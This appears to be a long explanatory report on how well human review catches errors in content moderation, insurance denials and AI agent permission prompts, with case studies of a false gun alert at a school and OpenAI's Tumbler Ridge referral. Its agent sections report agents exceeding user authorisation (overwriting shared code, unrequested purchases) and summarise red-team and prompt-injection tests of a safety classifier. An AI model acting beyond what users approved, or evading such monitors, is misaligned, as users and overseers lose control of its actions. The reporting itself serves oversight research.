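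YouTube mentions in passing what may be the most useful figure for judging human review: in a normal quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. The reviewers plainly weren't rubber-stamping the software's decisions, and appeals didn't come close to replacing them. In the spring, appeals restored 161,000 videos, at most a twelfth of the number reviewers normally clear. The difference doesn't measure the loss exactly, because people still reviewed some flagged videos during those months.

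YouTube had a reasonable case for removing videos before a person reviewed them. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) cites the chief product officer's figures that 44% of the videos removed that quarter had no views and over 70% had fewer than ten. If a video shows a child in danger, removing it before anyone sees it does far more good than removing it after a week in a queue. But YouTube removed harmless videos just as quickly, and their uploaders had to notice the mistake and appeal. By September 2020, YouTube was planning to bring back more human review.

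### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, and the platforms' more recent reports show what happens after these internal appeals.

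*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, blogger Maynard's compilation of those reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms reversed their decisions at least in part in 39.1% of these cases. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube's low rate could mean that its moderation is more accurate, that its users file weaker complaints or that its reviewers defer to the first decision. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

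At three minutes each, reviewing the 45.3 million complaints would take about 2.3 million hours, or about 2,500 people working for half a year. Companies of this size can afford that, but the platforms' counts don't show how long anyone spent on a case. In January 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

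YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year. Such penalties spare reviewers baseless complaints, but they may deter people who have valid complaints and are unsure of the rules.

Users who lose a complaint can take the case to an independent dispute body, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

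That figure looks like a harsh verdict on the platforms, but much of it may come from cases that they did not contest. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates the two. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days it may decide for the user by default. From April 2025 to March 2026, its decisions were as follows:

| Type of decision | Number | In the user's favour |
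|---|---|---|
| Content removed, Centre saw it | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up, Centre saw it | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended, Centre saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All cases in which the Centre saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Platform sent no content | 7,378 | All, by default |
| All decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

The last figure reflects how often platforms did not respond more than how often they were wrong. The Centre was least able to check suspensions, the most severe intervention here. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, but platforms sent the content in fewer than 150 cases. The Centre agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of the cases where it saw the evidence. Platforms may have chosen to send the cases they expected to win, so that rate can't be extended to the rest either.

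Platforms told the Centre that they could not find some of the content. YouTube objected in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). YouTube and the Centre have since agreed on how to share the data.

The row for content left up covers the opposite error. In these disputes, a user had reported a post and the platform had refused to remove it, so a successful appeal is an upward override. Organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted many of these appeals, often choosing posts they considered clear violations. The 63% is therefore a poor guide to the posts that platforms leave up in general, but it shows that classifiers and moderators miss many violations that outsiders can find.

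Users who win may also not get the result, because the bodies' decisions are not binding. At User Rights, a German dispute body, cases ended in line with its recommendation nearly 90% of the time for TikTok but only about 13% for Meta. Two people who co-wrote Eder and colleagues' overview work there. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to decide. A suspended user could therefore win by default after two months and still be suspended.

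### Meta's extra reviewers for selected accounts

A platform can rely less on appeals by having more people review posts before acting on them. Meta did this for some Facebook and Instagram users under a programme called cross-check. If its systems flagged a post from a listed account, such as a politician's, a celebrity's or a business partner's, the post stayed up while more reviewers examined it. Meta usually removed ordinary users' flagged posts before any further review.

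The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, examined the programme in a December 2022 advisory opinion. It accepted that a second review can prevent mistakes. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million errors a day. But decisions on the listed accounts took more than five days on average, and rule-breaking posts could reach most of their audience in that time. The Board also found that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments.

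Meta could not show the Board that cross-check produced more accurate decisions than its normal process, so it was unclear whether the extra levels of approval corrected errors or only delayed removals. The Board recommended that Meta separate accounts that deserve protection for their public importance from those that matter commercially, and hide severe violations while they are under review.

In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, including clearer criteria for listing accounts and work on the backlog. It declined to mark the protected accounts publicly. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would more often require several reviewers to agree before a removal, and that it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts. It also estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals had been mistakes. Reversal rates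 cannot provide this kind of estimate, but Meta published no method for outsiders to check it.

Cross-check shows that Meta considered review before enforcement worth paying for when a mistake would embarrass the company. A mistake may do just as much harm to an ordinary user, for instance if she sells her work through her account, but she had to rely on an appeal.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

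American health insurers can refuse to authorise a treatment in advance or refuse to pay for it afterwards. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the insurer Cigna handled some claims for treatment that patients had already received. Software called PxDx checked whether each test or procedure was on a list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and flagged any that were not. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

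The reviews took about 100 hours in total at 1.2 seconds a claim, and would have taken 15,000 hours at three minutes a claim. No doctor can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so this is among the clearest documented cases of rubber-stamping, even though the signatures met a formal requirement for medical review.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI, and that it sped up payment to doctors for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that no one was denied care, because patients had already received the treatment when the review took place. That distinguishes PxDx from a refusal in advance, but a patient could still be left with the bill. When Cigna considered adding one test to the system, it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to internal documents that ProPublica obtained.

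The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage for older and disabled Americans. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that these insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024 and denied about 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed roughly one denial in nine and left some 3.6 million uncontested. They won more than 80% of their appeals, so insurers reversed about 9% of all denials.

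Government inspectors have reviewed a random sample of denials, which the platforms mostly have not done with their own decisions. In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department reported that Medicare Advantage insurers had overturned 75% of the denials that people appealed, but that people had appealed only 1%. In 2022 the same office published a review of 250 authorisation denials and 250 payment denials from one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the denied payment claims met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. These error rates are far below the 75% reversal rate, as one would expect if people mostly appeal when they have a good case. If 13% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were also wrong, that would be more than half a million wrongful denials, though insurers' practices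 may have changed since 2019.

A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. Sometimes an insurer can approve a request only after the doctor sends a missing test result. Counting these cases as errors overstates how badly the first reviewer performed, although the patient still had to wait for approval.

Lawyers can also misread the reversal rate. A class action filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges a 90% error rate on the ground that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, fewer than 0.2% of all denials were reversed on appeal, and the error rate among denials that were never appealed is unknown. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides staff and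 does not make coverage decisions.

A 2024 US Senate subcommittee report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but the report does not separate the effect of automation from that of other changes in policy or in the requests themselves.

### Who pays for an uncorrected error

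When an organisation relies on appeals to correct errors, it learns of one only if the affected person has the time, health and confidence to object. A frail patient who needs rehabilitation this week will struggle to do that. If she gives up, an insurer that wrongly refused her keeps the money and records an unchallenged denial. A platform gains less from a wrongful removal, but it also saves the cost of a reviewer and leaves the user to catch the mistake.

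Insurers reply that checking requests in advance prevents useless or harmful treatment and holds down premiums, and that they approve more than nine in ten. Platforms cite the volume of content they handle and the harm that a threat or scam does while it waits for a moderator. Both arguments are sound for some decisions, and strongest where the intervention is mild and the organisation can undo it completely. For instance, while an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the disputed advertising income keeps accumulating and YouTube later pays it to whichever side turns out to be entitled to it, so acting first does little more than delay an innocent uploader's payment.

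The arguments for leaving human review until an appeal are much weaker when someone's livelihood depends on the account, or when a treatment works only if it starts in time. In these cases, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, provided they have more than 1.2 seconds to do so.

Organisations that act first can still relieve some of the burden on the people affected. If an appeal shows that a rule confuses two diagnoses, the insurer can find every other patient it refused under that rule and reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal. It can also have doctors re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials each month and publish the share that were wrong, as the inspectors did for one week in 2019.

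## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Companies that build agents usually put human review before the action, because a later appeal can restore a removed video but not a deleted database. Before some steps, the agent shows a permission prompt, which asks the user for approval. The reviewer is therefore the person who set the task and usually wants it finished.

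### How platforms sort an agent's actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual design as an approval gate. Some rules block dangerous actions outright, others let low-risk actions run without approval, and the user decides whether to allow the rest. Designers sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether it could be undone.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, compares how three companies involve the user:

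| Product | What the user does |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser | Confirms actions with real-world consequences; has to watch while the agent works on sensitive sites such as email; cannot get it to do certain high-risk tasks at all |
| Amazon's Bedrock Agents | Confirms an action, or takes control of it and changes it |
| LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | Approves, edits or rejects an action, under a policy set for each tool |

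Amazon's two options suit different errors. Suppose an agent proposes to refund a customer $500 when the right amount is $50. If the user can only confirm or refuse, refusing stops the mistake but leaves the customer without a refund. With "return of control", the user can correct the amount before the payment goes out. This takes longer, so it makes most sense where the agent often chooses the right action but gets the details wrong.

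### What users do with permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts in March 2026, according to the company's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

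Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. As with any low override rate, the figure alone can't show whether users are checking, because there may have been little to correct. The figure for plans shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangers in them. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach.

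In June 2026, 48% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let practically any command run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions ran under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. People who turn prompts off accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. At 20 seconds each, 200 prompts take more than an hour. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented one.

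### Anthropic's test of manual review

Anthropic therefore tested whether people catch a dangerous command when they see one. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that approves or blocks an agent's actions.

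The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Having these testers check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

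Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even when they were fresh.

The test has several limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not damage their own projects. Developers whose own databases are at risk may read commands more carefully, though they may also have grown used to trusting their agents. Anthropic chose the commands, and if it had developed its classifier on similar ones, the comparison would favour the classifier. The company also does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so readers cannot tell whether the testers were bad at recognising danger or just very reluctant to say no.

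### A classifier as the default approver

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, the classifier replaces most permission prompts. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some uses still start with manual approval, including a configuration for American health data.

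The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because developers can review and undo such edits. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's justifications don't affect its decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass re-examines them.

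Anthropic's earlier post reports that on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the slower second pass cleared some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first pass alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

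In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared copy of the code.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again. If no user is present, the program stops. A wrong block therefore usually leads to only one more attempt, so Anthropic can tolerate some false positives.

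Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the classifier catches more than a typical user does and that many users were already avoiding the prompts. For those users, the realistic alternative to the classifier is no check at all. But in a March post, the company warned that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users check changes to such infrastructure themselves.

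### How strong the evidence is

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer. In its data from real use, among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used auto mode for different work. A language model graded the harm. The auto mode figure would also be lower if the software flags harmless sessions more readily in that mode.

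Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic used the results to improve it, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to redirect the agent through instructions hidden in material it read, and none succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with these checks off, so this result reflects the models' own resistance much more than the classifier.

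No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the 1,053-person test. The closest independent comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

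| | User approves every action | Model decides when to ask | User sets rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who had to approve every action blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. But Anthropic's testers were also trying to write code, while the others only had to judge 18 prompts, each in plain language. So people may do reasonably well with a few clear requests, even if they do badly with a long series of technical ones.

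The model in the middle column referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved them 46% of the time. If a classifier only escalates actions, stopping the harmful ones still depends on the user's judgment. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, though, since users can welcome an action they didn't request. Most participants, for example, were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight.

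Users who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of these users to the group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two groups is less reliable. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, which suggests that users' sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

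People who reviewed every action also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. By the override inequality, reviewers like them raise accuracy only if more than about 9% of an agent's actions are unwanted. But refusing a required action usually causes only a short delay, so their review could be worthwhile even if far fewer actions are unwanted.

### What developers watch and what they miss

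A user who no longer sees prompts may lose track of the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so practices at other workplaces may differ.

These developers supervised the agent mostly by setting limits, writing instructions and agreeing on a plan with it before it started, and by reviewing the code after it finished. They rarely watched it work, and noticed trouble mainly through signs such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, so some developers stopped it and started again.

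Reviewing the finished code was hard too, because the developers had not written it and had to review it again after each fix. Several took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. How much they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

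Even when a developer reads every line, code review can also miss actions that permission prompts could in principle catch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some actions, such as running a command or reading a password, may never appear in a code change.

Users can approve actions less frequently and still pay attention. Bengio and colleagues cite usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users more often approved actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. But when manual prompts return after repeated blocks, the user may not have followed the past hour's work, and she now has to judge a case on which the agent and the classifier disagreed.

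### Reviewing plans and irreversible actions

Alternatively, users can approve a plan rather than each step. This takes one decision, and the plan is easy to change before work starts. Users also know what they want, which the software can only infer. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) focused on planning so that they would have less to supervise later. One developer had a second agent criticise the first agent's plan until the two agreed, though agents can also agree on a bad plan.

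Approving a plan doesn't control what the agent does afterwards. Someone who approves the step "Remove unused files", for example, may not know which files the agent will treat as unused. Plan review therefore works best alongside a check on the most dangerous actions.

A platform could show prompts only for actions that nobody can undo. Under Singapore's government guidance, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, humans should approve irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything beyond limits the user has set. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that users can reverse them together. Better undo functions would reduce the number of actions that need a prompt, but some actions would remain irreversible, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

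This approach depends on sorting actions correctly. Yan also tested a language model that read descriptions of tools and sorted the tools by their consequences. When a rule prohibited a type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the rest.

Sorting actions correctly can still miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses actions that are acceptable alone but, together with earlier ones, produce a result the user has ruled out. The paper's review screen shows the consequence of the next action and the steps that led to it. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than reviewers who read a full log with the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

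### Limits on workload and planted errors

An organisation with many agents can also limit how much each person reviews. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If requests exceed that maximum, the organisation would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

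Anthropic's results suggest that a cap would help but not be enough, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. An organisation also needs to measure what its reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend putting seeded errors into the approval queue, much as Anthropic did in its test. They also suggest having people judge real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference shows how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload.

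Reviewers should also be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access and reverse its actions. Organisations should reserve some decisions for people, so that people keep the skills to judge an agent's work.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this loss of skill is built into the way companies now deploy agents. A user who receives more output than she can examine starts approving it by habit. She does less of the underlying work herself, and so loses practice and knowledge of the project. She is then badly prepared when a rare, serious failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could reward agents for work that looks easy to approve.

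They propose changes to both the software and the job:

- Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent presents related actions as one batch, and stops for explicit verification before consequential ones.
- Employers plant errors, and give reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss them.
- Reviewers regularly do the work without AI.
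- Nobody approves an output from which they benefit.

The last proposal conflicts with how most people use agents, because the user who approves an action is also the one who wants the result. A company could require final approval from the user's colleague for changes to its live systems, but a developer working alone has nobody else to ask.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are needed, but point out that a tired reviewer may not use them.

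Mitchell and colleagues' warning is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, self-reports, and studies of chatbot use. Anthropic's test shows that attention declines within a session, but it doesn't measure loss of skill over months. To measure skill loss, a company could randomly assign developers to manual approval or auto mode for six months, then test both groups on the same planted errors. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, both groups should do worse than developers who had kept practising without an agent.

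## Three cases in which the chain of approval decided the outcome

Anthropic's test recorded how about a thousand people each responded to one dangerous command. Case reports trace a single flag through everyone who handled it, so they can reveal faults between approval levels, such as a correct decision that never reached the next person. They can't show how often such faults occur, because journalists and courts reconstruct the cases that ended with someone handcuffed or dead, not the thousands of alerts that somebody correctly cancelled. Hindsight also tends to make warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time.

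### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software from a company called Omnilert searches the images from more than 7,000 school cameras in the county for guns, and it flagged his crisp packet. The school district later published a timeline, reproduced in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. The table adds what Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner about its own staff:

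| Time | Who acted | What they did | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's software, then its monitoring staff | Flagged the packet, then confirmed that it looked like a gun | An image, a short video and the camera's location |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police department | Cancelled the alert | Nothing to the police; cancellations go to school staff for information |
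| 7:17 | The principal | Told the police officer assigned to the school | The alert, without the cancellation |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon |
| 7:23 | Police | Arrived at the school | |

By the student's account, officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet.

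Omnilert's reviewer approved the false positive, and the district's reviewers corrected it within two minutes, so an auditor who read only the alert log would count the case as a success. But the district had also sent the alert to the principal, who could not validate or cancel it but could call for help. The district's spokesperson said the principal did not know about the cancellation. It is unclear whether the notice failed to arrive or she missed it.

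The safety officials' override closed the case only in Omnilert's system. They had 11 minutes to telephone the principal before she acted. A police department employee was among the people who cancelled the alert, yet the precinct still sent officers. Some of the doubt also disappeared at each handover. The principal had an alert from a camera system that sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the officers had a report of an armed person. The department said the officers responded proportionately to the information they had, which may well be true.

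The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's remedies are reminders. Annual safety training will cover what to do with an alert, principals with concerns are to contact a senior official directly, and the police will remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These all depend on someone remembering a rule while believing there is a gunman outside. The district could instead withhold the alert from principals until the safety staff have decided, or have the precinct check with the safety office before it sends anyone.

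Charles County, also in Maryland, already does something like the first. Its Omnilert alerts go only to the security team, whose director, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner that principals are not security experts. He sends them a picture and asks who the child is, so they can help identify the child without having to handle a gun alert alone. But if his team wrongly dismisses a real gun, nobody in the building will have had a warning. Stoddard says his district has had no false positives, but he also describes following up on children with toy weapons, so he may be using a narrower definition.

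### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

At Kenwood, the reviewers decided correctly, but their decision did not bind anyone else. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the dispute is over whether reviewers gave the right advice and someone above them rejected it.

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

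The company and the people suing it disagree about what happened between the flag and the ban. The table draws on O'Leary's letter and on Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*:

| | What OpenAI states | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Reviewers found no credible and imminent planning that met the threshold for a referral | Investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people |
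| The decision | The investigations and legal teams set and apply the standards, and report to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon | Investigators recommended telling the police, and the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them |
| Senior executives | The head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, took no part in the original decision | Lehane or somebody under him decided, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it |
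| Motive | Public relations played no part | The company put its image ahead of public safety |

One complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Kwon called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false", but in the statement Bond quotes, he did not address whether any investigator had recommended a referral. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that some employees urged managers to contact the police. This supports part of the plaintiffs' account but does not establish who made the final decision or why.

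Both sides could have been right about the danger. OpenAI's threshold at the time required a risk to be both credible and imminent, and the attack came eight months later. An investigator could have considered the threat credible while a manager correctly concluded that it was not imminent. In that case the threshold was at fault, and a more careful reviewer applying it would have reached the same result.

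The ban also failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on the user's chat history, describes repeated conversations about building and using firearms up to February 2026. By September 2025 she had uploaded a photograph of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed. Judging by these reports, the evidence became much stronger after June, when no reviewer was looking at it.

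OpenAI argues in court that her use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. It adds that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). January was five months before the ban, so either the figures combine both accounts or the second account already existed when OpenAI closed the first. If the second account already existed, a search for her other accounts in June might have found it.

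### What a lower threshold costs

O'Leary says experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped OpenAI refine its more flexible referral criteria, and that OpenAI would now refer the June account under them. In the letter, OpenAI also promises a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which software flags a conversation.

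OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, more than 25 times the number Mint reported for 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. The company now seems to approach the authorities about its users more often than governments ask it for their content.

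OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but Rijo points out that it has not published how many led to arrests or charges, or which countries they concerned. Since attackers are so rare, a lower threshold will mostly add people who would never have hurt anybody, unless the extra evidence reviewers consider is very good.

In one of the two cases that OpenAI cites as successes, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, according to a news report that Rijo summarises. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If he meant what he wrote, the referral may have saved the boy's life, but his lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators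 only what he had typed, without the chatbot's replies.

If the lawyer is right about the replies, the investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged the man or was writing a story with him. The context, like the cancellation at Kenwood, then did not reach the people who needed it. A police report should therefore include enough of the conversation to show what the messages meant, along with any doubts the reviewers had. Including more context also reduces the user's privacy, because it usually reveals more about their family, health and private life.

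The acceptable number of mistaken referrals depends largely on how the police respond. Suppose one referral in a hundred prevents a killing. Many people would probably accept 99 needless visits from a trained officer who talks to the user and leaves, but far fewer would accept 99 innocent people spending 54 days in jail. OpenAI controls the number of referrals but not the police response, which varies by country. Users in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect its owner to call the police, and then neither the software nor the reviewers would detect the warning signs.

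An appeal to OpenAI can restore a banned account, but it cannot undo a referral that the police have already read. Protecting an innocent user therefore depends almost entirely on review before the referral.

OpenAI can also make changes other than lowering the threshold for police reports. It is adding milder steps, such as letting ChatGPT end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and possibly pausing the account if this happens several times. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if the company deactivates their child's account over violence. These steps reveal less to outsiders than a police report does, though software can end a conversation without human approval.

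The Tumbler Ridge case supports better follow-up at least as strongly as it supports more referrals. If OpenAI had found the second account, its staff could have reassessed the user based on the firearms conversations, without lowering the referral threshold for everyone else. Searching for banned users requires the company to match identities across accounts, and anyone it banned by mistake would stay under suspicion. But such searches affect far fewer people than a general change in the criteria.

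OpenAI plans to update its safety report every six months but, according to Rijo, has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful information would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger and what happened to the other people OpenAI reported.

### The lawsuits over the missing referral

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 suits in a federal court in California, according to Infobae. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

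OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there, and because the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment and firearms rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 18 November the company also asked the judge to dismiss the claims on their merits. It argues that the US constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with a chatbot, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police.

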